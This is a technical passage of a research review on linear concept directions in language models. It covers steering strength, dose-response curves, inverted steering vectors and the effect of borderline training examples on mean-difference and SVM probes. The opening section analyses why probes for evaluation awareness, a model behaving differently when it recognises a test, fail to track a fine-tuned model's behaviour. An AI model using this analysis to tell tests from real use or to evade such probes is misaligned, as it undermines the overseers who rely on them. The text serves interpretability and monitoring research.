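At the last position before the model began to reason, these four directions had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four collections of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The label comes from the model's behaviour and has only two values, so the test measures presence or absence in less obvious cases and can't assess how the directions space intermediate degrees.

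If awareness is weak in these cases, the scores should still shift slightly in the right direction. For normal distributions with equal spread, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.56, which equals the highest of the four medians. Weak awareness could explain an AUROC slightly above 0.5, but not one reliably below it. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, all four directions had AUROCs below 0.5. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval for at least one of them, TH-16, includes 0.5.

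The results on BBH, a capability benchmark, are harder to reconcile with weak awareness. TH-16 had an AUROC of 0.931 just before the reasoning and 0.427 at its start, where the confidence interval was entirely below 0.5. The high value is misleading because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Still, a direction that detected weak awareness should not reverse between positions.

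The change of context has better support. The four directions come from descriptions of the situation, while the trained model mostly reacted to the format of the question. Over 3,176 prompts, the section sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). Its correlation with remarks about someone's intention to evaluate the model was slightly negative (−0.09). Being told about an evaluation and recognising an exam question may change the activations in different ways, even though both count as evaluation awareness.

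The training examples and the test also involve different models, because the researchers computed every direction on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another mean-difference direction from the original model reached 0.794 on WildChat and a median of 0.661. Its examples were passages of the original model's reasoning, sorted by whether a judge found that they showed awareness of a test. These passages resemble the test cases more closely than outright statements do. On the two collections designed to study evaluation awareness, however, this direction was also no better than chance, at 0.512 and 0.527.

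TH-16 has some connection to the behaviour. Steering with it towards evaluation raised the share of WildChat answers containing the section sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards real use lowered it to 0.9%. But a direction that can change responses through steering may still be a poor measure of what the model has recognised when it isn't being steered.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the degree and the context independently. They could vary only the degree by grading the original descriptions, from a statement that the conversation is certainly a test to one that it might be. Placing the strongest statement before WildChat conversations and exam questions would vary only the context. Donnelly and colleagues already used a system prompt like this, and it raised the share of WildChat answers with the section sign to 62.1%. If the directions scored those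 prompts higher with the statement than without it, they would still work in the new context, and weak awareness would become a more plausible reason for their failure on the other prompts.

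## Steering a model to an intermediate degree

If a direction runs from one extreme to the other, it is natural to expect half of it to add half of the concept. For the projection score, this is guaranteed. Adding *α* times *v* to an activation *h*, where *α* is the steering coefficient, gives a score of

$$v \cdot (h + \alpha v) = v \cdot h + \alpha |v|^2$$

The gap between the average scores of the two extremes is also |*v*|², so a coefficient of 0.5 raises the score by half the gap. In the politeness example, it moves the average rude request from 2 to 12, halfway to the polite average of 22. A halfway score doesn't show that the model will write something moderately polite, because that depends on how the later layers respond to the new activation. If the path between the extremes is curved, this activation may be unlike any the model produces by itself.

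### How the next word depends on the coefficient

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of the coefficient in a much simplified language model. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. A token's probability depends only on whether the context shares its concept, and is higher when it does. The model has no layers. It stores one activation for each context, multiplies it by a matrix and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The paper assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

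For each token *z*, let *M*(*z*) be the average logarithm of its probability after the positive contexts minus the average after the negative ones. Steering with the mean-difference direction then reweights the original probabilities *p*(*z*) exponentially:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose only "good", "superb" and "awful" can follow "The service was". After a negative context, their probabilities are 4%, 1% and 95%. After a positive context, they are 30%, 60% and 10%. The values of *M* are therefore ln(30/4) = 2.01, ln(60/1) = 4.09 and ln(10/95) = −2.25. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a negative context, the three weights are 0.04 × *e*^1.01 = 0.110, 0.01 × *e*^2.05 = 0.077 and 0.95 × *e*^−1.13 = 0.308. They add up to 0.495, so the probability of "good" is 0.110 / 0.495, or 22%.

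| Coefficient | "good" (%) | "superb" (%) | "awful" (%) | All praise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 16 | 62 | 38 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 84 | 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 100 |

Adding the direction to a negative prompt with a coefficient of 1 reproduces the positive context exactly, raising praise from 5% to 90%. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 38% praise, below the midpoint of 47.5%. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 adds 33 percentage points, from 0.5 to 1 adds 52, and from 1 to 1.5 adds only 9. Adding half the direction to a prompt that already produces 90% praise would therefore add only 9 points, compared with 33 for a negative prompt.

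The probability of "good" rises and then falls. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha\big)$$

where the last term is the average of *M* over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering favours tokens with a high *M*, so this average rises with the coefficient. Once it passes 2.01, "good" starts to lose ground to "superb". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token has a single peak, apart from those with the highest *M*, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall. The total for the target concept always rises, along a roughly S-shaped curve.

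As the degree of praise rises, we would want the model to shift from mild words to strong ones. But *M* measures how much more often a word follows positive contexts than negative ones, not how much praise it expresses. If critics sometimes wrote "superb" sarcastically but never "pleasant", then "pleasant" could have the higher *M*, and a large coefficient would favour the milder word.

The theory also predicts that, for small coefficients, steering raises the model's average prediction error on ordinary text with the square of the coefficient, so halving a small coefficient cuts the added error to about a quarter. Real transformers also rescale their activations, which the simplified model leaves out. The researchers show that because of this rescaling, a very large coefficient makes the output depend only on the direction, not the prompt.

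### Half the answers or half the degree

To check the theory, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real language models towards 12 concepts, including joy, depression and evil. They sampled answers at many coefficients, and a judge model marked whether each answer contained the concept. The share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, a punctuation mark had become the most likely next token and the answers broke down.

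This share doesn't measure how joyful the answers are. If the judge finds joy in half of them, each answer may be mildly joyful, or half may be exuberant and the rest flat. The S shape doesn't show how the degree of joy changes either. If the joy in each answer rose in a straight line with some random scatter, a judge who marked every answer above a fixed level as joyful would produce an S-shaped curve.

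A judge that scores each answer from 0 to 100 avoids the second problem, but averaging the scores can still hide the first. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used this kind of score to audit 53 traits in two models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the positive examples for "evil", so the direction came from a fine-tuned version of it. At the best setting, steering gave an average evil score of 61.61, with a spread of ±44.42. If this spread is the standard deviation across answers, it is close to the largest possible for that average, 48.6, which would require every answer to score either 0 or 100. At most about 21% of the answers could then have scored between 25 and 75, so most must have been near one extreme or the other, even though the average looks like a moderate degree of evil.

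This evidence covers one trait in one model, and a model trained to refuse may be especially likely to give all-or-nothing answers. Still, researchers need to report the distribution of scores at each coefficient, as well as the average, to show that steering produces intermediate degrees.

### Dose-response curves for many traits

The rest of Zeng and colleagues' audit covers a wider range of traits, from sarcasm to patience. They computed mean-difference directions from responses to opposing instructions and steered with coefficients from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. They sorted the traits by their average score without steering and by the gain at a coefficient of 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried.

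| Class | Score without steering | Gain at coefficient 2.5 | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, with an upward trend in at least one layer | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable direction | 1 | 5, plus "evil" |

The largest gains were for exaggerated or unwanted styles, such as hyperbole and hallucination. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

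These classes don't show whether an intermediate coefficient produces an intermediate degree of the trait. They compare only no steering with the largest coefficient, apart from loosely requiring an upward trend. A steerable trait could therefore rise evenly, or stay flat and jump at the end. The natural class is also partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points. Getting a moderately empathetic answer from a model that is already very empathetic would require subtracting the direction, and the researchers did not test negative coefficients systematically.

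The effect of a coefficient also depends on which other directions the researcher adds. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 107 pairs, at least one trait scored more than 20 points below the highest score it had reached when steered alone. They conclude that a slider is a poor metaphor for such a direction.

A trait can weaken again at larger coefficients. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing to extraversion to impersonating Marie Curie. Trait scores generally rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Two coefficients can therefore give the same trait score, with less coherent text at the larger one, so someone who chooses by trait score alone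 could pick the wrong coefficient.

This fall doesn't contradict the theory, in which the total probability of the concept's words always rises. The theory describes a single next word in a model without layers, whereas the judge in this study read whole answers. A model that keeps repeating "vegan" uses the concept's words but doesn't convincingly imitate a vegan. The loss of relevance also fits the prediction that very large coefficients make the prompt irrelevant.

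Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20. A coefficient of 1 adds the full difference between the positive and negative examples, so the study has no data on adding half of it. They also report that with more training examples, steering kept improving up to higher coefficients, for example with the vegan persona. A coefficient of 2 may therefore produce a different amount of the trait for a direction built from 20 examples than for one built from 200.

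Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest coefficient before the output degenerates, then choosing the best coefficient below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. This procedure is meant to produce as much of the concept as possible. To reach a moderate degree, researchers could have people or a judge model rate answers generated with coefficients across that range, then pick the coefficient whose answers cluster around the target. They would have to repeat this for each trait and model, and perhaps for each kind of prompt.

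### One coefficient for every word

People who hear that some pets prefer to sleep in the sun usually infer that not all do. They are much less likely to infer from "warm" that something is not hot. These inferences are called scalar implicatures, and people draw them to different degrees for different words. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) tested whether steering preserves these differences in four language models.

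The test used 121 pairs of a weaker and a stronger word, such as "some" and "all". For each pair, GPT-4o wrote sets of three sentences that differed only in whether they used the weaker word, the stronger word or the negated stronger word ("some", "all" or "not all"). Cho subtracted the activations of the "all" sentences from those of the "not all" sentences to get a direction, then added multiples of it to the activation of the "some" sentence. Cho counted the result as the reading "some but not all" if its cosine similarity was higher to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence.

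Adding the same multiple of *v* for every pair made this reading far more common, but the ranking of pairs by how strongly the model favored it was unrelated to their ranking before steering (rank correlations of −0.02 to 0.05). Steering may have changed the ranking because it affects some pairs more than others. Let *n* and *a* be the activations of the "not all" and "all" sentences for one pair. Adding *αv* to the activation of the "some" sentence raises its dot product with *n*, relative to its dot product with *a*, by *α* times *v* · (*n* − *a*). When *α* is large, this amount can outweigh the model's original preference. A smaller coefficient might have kept more of the original order.

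Cho then divided the pairs into five grades, with larger coefficients for words that should trigger the inference more readily. Fewer sentences shifted to the "not all" reading, and the rank correlation with the original order rose to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho takes this as evidence that the models represent graded differences, which steering can recover. The result is weak evidence about the direction itself, because the coefficients already contained the grades. If the original preferences were loosely related to the grades, steering by grade would produce a correlation even if the direction treated every pair alike. Cho also measured the outcome as similarity between activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would interpret or write sentences differently.

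### Towards one pole or towards the concept

Adding a fixed multiple of a direction moves every activation the same distance, wherever it starts. To reach a chosen projection score, the coefficient has to depend on the current one:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{target score} - \text{current score}}{|v|^2}$$

In the politeness example, reaching the target score of 12 requires a coefficient of 0.4 for "Give me the file, idiot", which scores 4, and −0.4 for the apologetic request, which scores 20. Using the same positive coefficient for both would bring the rude request closer to neutral but make the apologetic one more effusive.

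A result on sentiment shows how much the starting point matters. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B-IT on prompts that invited either positive or negative answers. They wanted to strengthen the sentiment each prompt invited, so steering on a negative prompt counted as a success if it made the answer more negative. The table gives the share of prompts on which steering succeeded.

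| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The standard direction points from negative to positive, so it should make negative answers less negative, and it usually did. The 0.16 therefore doesn't mean that it failed. But it can't make a model more emotional in general, because that requires movement towards both ends of the scale. "Sentiment" covers both aims. Applying half of the standard direction would bring an angry answer closer to the middle, but as in the earlier film example, that could mean a calm answer, a mixed one or one with no opinion.

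The third method uses a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which the pooled positive and negative activations are strong and shrinks the rest. Multiplying an activation by this matrix doesn't push it towards either pole. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the results as balanced, but on negative prompts the conceptor strengthened the sentiment less than half the time. They also tried a mean difference suited to the broader aim, subtracting the average activation for random sentences from the average for both poles combined. On 500 new prompts, this direction succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 68% for the conceptor. These figures measure only whether the sentiment increased, not how strong it became.

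### Directions that read well and steer backwards

Steering along a direction can push the output the wrong way even when the direction separates positive from negative examples almost perfectly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy found such directions in three language models, for five concepts including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking (*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, 2026). They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they computed a mean-difference direction, measured how well it separated the examples, and then steered only that head along it.

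In one head of Qwen 2.5 14B, the direction for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97. But adding more of it shifted the model's answers further away from wealth-seeking, and subtracting it shifted them towards wealth-seeking. The rank correlation between the steering coefficient and the concept score was −1.

A head could respond strongly to a concept while its output restrains that concept later in the network, much as sweat is a good sign that a person is hot, but sweating more cools them down. Torop and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause, but they found a sign of this effect. Adding an inverted direction always raises the projection score in its own head, by the same arithmetic as before, but it tended to lower the scores in later heads that also detect the concept. Using the average change in those later scores, they could tell whether a direction was normal or inverted in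 81% of 90 cases.

The researchers searched for the clearest inversions, three for each combination of model and concept, so these examples can't show how common inversion is. A second set of experiments suggests that inversion matters in practice. These used an established method that steers many heads at once, choosing those whose directions best separate the positive and negative examples. When the researchers reversed the directions that their test marked as inverted, the results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Most of the directions discussed so far apply to a whole layer rather than a single head, and inversion may be rarer there. But Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering whole layers had the opposite of the intended effect on 3 to 50% of inputs, depending on the model, the data and the layer.

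Even when steering works in the right direction, greater separation between the positive and negative examples doesn't necessarily improve it. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between this separation and the average trait score under steering. That sample size gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. The paper describes the separation as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which one the correlation uses. If it uses activations, the lack of a clear relationship may be because a longer direction gives a bigger push at the same coefficient. This would help before the peak and do harm after it, and the two effects could cancel out.

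Conversely, the evaluation-awareness direction TH-16 steered the model's behaviour but mostly failed to predict it. Martorell and Bianchi's steering check on their happiness direction is therefore weak evidence about whether the direction measures happiness in ordinary replies.

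## How borderline examples change the direction

Researchers could add borderline examples to the training sets so that the direction scores intermediate inputs better. The methods described so far have no middle label, so each borderline example must go into the positive or negative set. How far the direction then turns depends on which set the examples go into, where their activations lie, and how the researchers compute the direction.

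### Borderline examples in both sets

Let *p* be the average activation of the clear positive examples and *n* the average of the clear negative ones, so that *v* = *p* − *n*. Suppose a researcher replaces a share *e* of each set with borderline examples, and that these have the same average activation *m* in both sets. This happens, apart from chance differences, when a coin toss decides each label. The new mean difference is

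$$\big[(1-e)\,p + e\,m\big] - \big[(1-e)\,n + e\,m\big] = (1-e)\,v$$

The borderline average cancels, wherever it lies. The direction stays the same, and its length falls to 1 − *e* times what it was.

As with random label errors, the sampling noise doesn't shrink along with the difference, so chance turns the estimated direction further. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the covariance of a mean difference, which describes how much it varies between samples, is

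$$\frac{\Sigma_p}{N_p} + \frac{\Sigma_n}{N_n}$$

where each Σ is the covariance of the activations in one set and each *N* is the number of examples in it. If the borderline examples leave this spread about the same, restoring the original precision takes 1/(1 − *e*)² times as many examples, or about twice as many when *e* is 0.3.

This is a serious problem for small sets. Two independent estimates of the direction have a cosine similarity of roughly |*v*|² / (|*v*|² + *s*²), where *s*² is the total variance of the noise. In the story experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues, directions from 8 stories per pole had a cosine similarity of about 0.43. If 30% of those stories had been borderline, the similarity would have been about 0.27. Directions computed from halves of the full 1,000 stories had a similarity of 0.994, which the same change would lower only to about 0.99.

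Experiments support this account of sampling noise. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept a set of clear positive examples fixed and compared it with random sets of *N* ordinary inputs, with *N* ranging from 10 to 300. They computed 50 directions at each size for image, text, tabular and image-text models. The variance of the directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N* for mean differences, logistic regression and SVMs. On tabular data, the mean difference varied least for a given amount of computing time.

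Adding more data removes only the part of a change in direction that is due to chance. If the mix of examples in the sets has changed the direction, a larger sample with the same mix will reproduce that change more precisely. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of random examples, not the share of borderline ones. They use "borderline points" in a different sense, to mean inputs for which moving along the direction has almost no effect on the model's prediction.

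### Borderline examples in one set

Labelling rules often send most borderline examples to the same side. In the emotion competition described earlier, a text rated 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 for sadness counts as sad. If only the positive set receives borderline examples, the new mean difference is

$$v' = v - e\,(p - m)$$

Suppose the clear positive examples average (1, 0), the clear negative ones (−1, 0) and the borderline ones (0, 1). If borderline examples make up 30% of the positive set (*e* = 0.3), the difference between the positive and negative averages changes from (2, 0) to (2, 0) − 0.3 × (1, −1) = (1.7, 0.3), which turns the direction by about 10 degrees.

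Only the distance between *m* and the line through the two clear averages can turn the direction. Let *d* be this distance as a share of the length of *v*, and let σ be the rescaled score of *m*, from 0 at the negative average to 1 at the positive one. The angle θ of the turn is given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{e\,d}{1 - e\,(1 - \sigma)}$$

The table applies this formula to the midpoints of the three arcs from the earlier discussion of curved paths.

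| Share of the positive set that is borderline | 90-degree arc | 180-degree arc | 270-degree arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1° | 3° | 7° |
| 30% | 4° | 10° | 23° |
| 50% | 8° | 18° | 39° |

A researcher could also sort the borderline examples by which side of neutral they fall on. If those just above neutral average *m*₊ and those just below average *m*₋, the new difference is (1 − *e*)*v* + *e*(*m*₊ − *m*₋). The second term tilts the direction towards the slope of the path at its middle. On a symmetrical arc that slope is parallel to *v*, so adding the borderline examples doesn't change the direction. No choice of labels would help with the 270-degree arc, because an arc longer than a half circle doubles back along every straight line.

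Ambiguity may move the activations of borderline examples off the line between clear positive and clear negative ones. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) looks for directions that encode ambiguity by subtracting the average activation of clear sentences from that of matched ambiguous ones, separately for each kind of ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks for signals of ambiguity in individual neurons. If a model represents ambiguity separately from politeness, then adding requests whose politeness raters dispute to the polite set alone would give the politeness direction an ambiguity component. Adding them equally to both sets would cancel it. Examples that raters agree are moderately polite might not have this component.

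Comparing examples of a concept with random inputs, as Kim and colleagues did with stripes, is a more extreme case of one-sided mixing. The negative set then contains examples with whatever degrees of the concept occur in ordinary data, so the direction runs from the average of ordinary data to the average of the clear positives. Schnoor and colleagues warn that concept directions can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice of examples.

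### Why a support vector machine turns further

A mean difference weights every example in a set equally, but a maximum-margin SVM depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, which are often the borderline ones. With two clear positive examples at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and two clear negative ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), both methods give the direction (1, 0). Now suppose we add a borderline positive example at (0.5, 1) and a borderline negative one at (−0.5, −1).

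The positive examples now average (2.17, 0.33) and the negative ones (−2.17, −0.33). Their difference is (4.33, 0.67), so the difference-of-means direction turns by about 9 degrees. For the SVM, the boundary perpendicular to (1, 0) would now have a margin of only 0.5 units on each side. The widest possible margin is 1.09 units, with a boundary perpendicular to (4, 5), so the SVM direction turns by 51 degrees.

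The contrast grows with more clear examples. The table compares the turn when each side has 2 clear examples, one at each of two points, with the turn when each side has 100, with 50 at each of the same two points. Each side has one borderline example in both cases.

| Method | Turn with 2 clear examples per side | Turn with 100 clear examples per side |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 9° | 0.2° |
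| Mean difference with covariance correction | 38° | 1.4° |
| Maximum-margin SVM | 51° | 51° |

The covariance correction in the second row multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance. This reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same group vary widely. The borderline positive case is low on the first number but high on the second, so giving weight to the second number brings that case's score closer to the scores of the other positive examples.

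Logistic regression can behave like the SVM. When a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up all the weights always reduces the loss, so without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) they keep growing. Once an example has a high score on its correct side, its loss shrinks roughly exponentially as that score rises. If the weights are (10, 0), the borderline positive example scores 5 and the clear ones score 30, so the borderline one contributes about 72 billion times as much to the loss as each clear one. Further training then responds almost entirely to the examples nearest the boundary.

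Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, cite a proof that logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction when the positive and negative examples can be separated perfectly. They got clearly different solutions with Adam, another common training algorithm. With 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, they could separate the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts they tested, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were images.

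Regularisation makes the direction depend less on the nearest examples. Ridge regression fits the labels +1 and −1 with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Schnoor and colleagues show that its direction approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows, if the two sets are the same size. In the example with two clear cases per side, the direction turns 38 degrees with a penalty of 0, 21 with a penalty of 10, and 11 with a penalty of 100, compared with 9 for the mean difference.

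Many SVMs also allow examples inside the margin, with a penalty that the researcher sets. In the usual formulation, a penalty of 0.39 or more still gives the full 51 degrees in this example. A penalty of 0.2 gives 36 degrees, and 0.05 gives about 1. Researchers who report using "an SVM" or "logistic regression" without stating the penalty therefore omit a setting that can matter more than the borderline examples.

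### Whether a turn is a correction

The size of a turn doesn't show whether the new direction is better. In the earlier quarter-circle example, the difference between the extremes was 45 degrees away from the direction (0, 1), which recovered the value *z* exactly. Replacing half of the positive set with examples of *z* = 0.5 reduces the angle to 37 degrees, while replacing half of the negative set with them instead increases it to 51 degrees. Even the first change helps little, raising the rescaled score of *z* = 0.5 only from 0.32 to 0.34.

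Turning the direction can also damage an order that was correct. In the example with borderline activations at (0, 1), the activations could lie on a half circle, which a direction built from the clear extremes alone would order perfectly. After the 10-degree turn, the average score peaks when the concept's degree is 0.94 and then falls.

Added examples are most useful when they separate the concept from something that accompanies it. In the earlier praise example, the direction (1, 2) gave emphatic wording twice the weight of praise. If half of the positive examples are now moderate praise in plain wording, with an average of (0.5, 0), and half of the negative ones are emphatic texts without praise, with an average of (0, 2), the positive set averages (0.75, 1) and the negative set (0, 1). The difference is (0.75, 0), so the weight on emphasis disappears. Only half of this correction comes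 from borderline cases, the moderate praise, because emphatic texts without praise are clear negative examples.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that a truth direction trained on affirmative statements about cities worked for affirmative statements about scientific facts but not for negated ones. Adding negated statements, which were clear examples of a new kind, fixed this and also improved the separation of true from false statements joined by "and" or "or". This correction may not work in every setting, because Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions vary considerably with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

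A new direction can separate the two sets better and still match the concept less closely. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space* by adding concepts to images, for example a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They found the concept's true direction by comparing the activations for each image with and without the timestamp. In one network, an SVM separated the two groups better than the mean difference did, but the mean difference was closer to the true direction at every layer they tested. The SVM had adjusted its weights to cancel unrelated variation, which helps it separate the examples but also turns its direction away from the concept.

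In a more extreme example, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect an object such as a horse, collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second classifier with those lookalikes as its only positive examples. On real images of the objects, the second type of classifier averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. Replacing every genuine positive example with a lookalike lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points, so accuracy would be a poor way to detect a 10-degree change in direction.

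Examples that were not used to compute the direction would give better evidence. If adding borderline examples corrects the direction, the scores should follow the ratings more closely among intermediate examples, including those from another source. The scores should also depend less on accompanying features, such as length or formality, when the degree of the concept stays the same. The comparison Pahde and colleagues used is also possible with text, if a writer can change how polite a request is without changing anything else.

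### Directions built only at the boundary

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, goes further and uses only the examples nearest the boundary. Given two groups of activations, the method finds pairs that are close together, with one activation from each group. It scales the difference within each pair to the same length, then looks for the vector most similar to these differences on average. In the six-example case above, it would find only one pair, (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The resulting direction is (1, 2), a turn of 63 degrees, which is even larger than the SVM's.

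Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. For almost every pair of digits, moving along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit more than moving along an ordinary classifier direction. The boundary vectors were also more consistent with each other. The sum of the vector from one digit to a second and the vector from the second to a third was more often a good match for the vector from the first to the third.

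The method depends on few examples, so its vectors might overfit to them. Walker acknowledges this risk in a larger network that classifies small photographs, where the number of pairs fell in later layers, but reports that the vectors still represented the relationship between the concepts. In the digit network, a vector built from boundary examples changed the classification of other examples with a smaller push than the classifier direction needed, which is evidence against overfitting there.

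These results provide little evidence about degree. An image near the boundary between 0 and 6 may show a badly written digit, but it doesn't have a moderate amount of "6" the way a request can be moderately polite. Walker chose pairs by distance in activation space, without asking people which images were ambiguous. The main tests also measure how strongly a vector changes the network's output, and the steering experiments showed that a direction can change the output strongly and still be a poor measure of the concept.

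### Statements that are neither true nor false

Another option is to give the difficult cases a class of their own. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses separate classes for true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no information about whether the last kind is true. The researchers tested 16 language models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

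The first probes, which included a mean-difference probe, were trained on only the true and false statements, with an added procedure for leaving unusual cases unclassified. They still often confidently labelled the invented statements as true or false, although these, like the film's running time, don't belong on the scale. Probes trained on true, false and invented statements did substantially better.

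Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. The two directions were not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be 1 if both lay on one line and 2 if they were perpendicular, was 1.73 for an ordinary SVM and 1.93 for the researchers' own method. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically.

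The third class could produce much of this result by itself. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, *k*), so that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line. If "everything else" weights the other two classes equally, the mean difference between true and the rest is (1.5, −*k*/2), and between false and the rest it is (−1.5, −*k*/2). Their cosine similarity is

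$$\frac{k^2 - 9}{k^2 + 9}$$

The cosine similarity is −1, the value for exact opposites, only if the invented statements lie on the line from false to true. It is −0.8 if *k* = 1, and −0.5 if the averages for true, false and invented statements are equally far apart. With the usual definition of effective rank, the two reported values correspond to cosine similarities of about −0.8 and −0.5. This match is only suggestive, because the probes were not mean differences. Still, the result supports the idea that invented statements lie off the line from false to true more strongly than the idea that truth and falsehood need separate lines.

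The third class did not clearly improve steering either. The researchers' three-class method produced a direction for true statements with a standardised effect of 0.439 on the model's preference for correct answers. The mean difference between true and false statements had an effect of 0.155, but the method from *Truth is Universal*, which also used only true and false statements, reached 0.411.

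Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing what happens when difficult examples move from the negative set to the positive set. They expanded this set of statements with ones about fictional things, such as the city of Bikini Bottom. Their baseline probes separated true statements from all the others. They then moved one kind of fictional or invented statement into the positive set, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true test statements it no longer classified as true. The table combines the results for 21 models. The moved statements' share of the new positive set is calculated from the sizes of the full collections.

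| Topic | Statements moved to the positive set | Share of the new positive set (%) | True statements lost, mean difference (%) | True statements lost, SVM-based probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Fictional | 20 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Cities | Invented, names resembling fictional ones | 26 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Cities | Invented, names resembling real ones | 39 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Medicines | Fictional | 21 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
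| Medicines | Invented, names resembling fictional ones | 25 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Medicines | Invented, names resembling real ones | 25 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Words | Fictional | 50 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| Words | Invented, words resembling fictional ones | 49 | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Words | Invented, words resembling real ones | 59 | 12.3 | 4.1 |

The mean difference lost more true statements than the SVM-based probe in every row, although it turned much less in the six-example case. In that case, a single borderline example close to the boundary moved the SVM but hardly affected the average. In these rows, the moved statements made up a fifth or more of the positive set, enough to shift its average considerably. In thousands of dimensions, an SVM may be able to put a whole new group on the positive side without moving many true statements off it. The SVM-based probe also used every token of a statement, so the two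 methods differ in more than how they compute the direction.

The mean difference tended to lose more when the moved statements made up a larger share, but the kind of statement mattered too. The two sets of invented medical statements made up equal shares but led to losses of 7.5% and 5.2%. The researchers did not vary the share of any one kind in steps, and each move changed both the positive and negative sets.

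The number of lost statements is also an imperfect measure of how far the direction turned, because a probe can lose true statements when its threshold moves. When Dies and colleagues moved random noise into the positive set instead, the mean-difference probe lost 32 to 73% of the true statements. If noise is centred on the average of all the real activations, its mean lies on the line between the two group means, so adding it should shorten a plain mean difference without turning it. The threshold, a covariance correction or the way the noise was generated may explain the losses. Dies and colleagues attribute the losses to the probe's reliance on group averages and consider the SVM-based probe better suited to their purpose.

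None of the moved statements was moderately true. Some of the lost ones may have been, since the statements that changed sides included recurring examples of loose or graded relationships, such as whether a violin is a string. Such statements could be the first to change sides under any disturbance if they score close to the threshold.

### A test that varies the share

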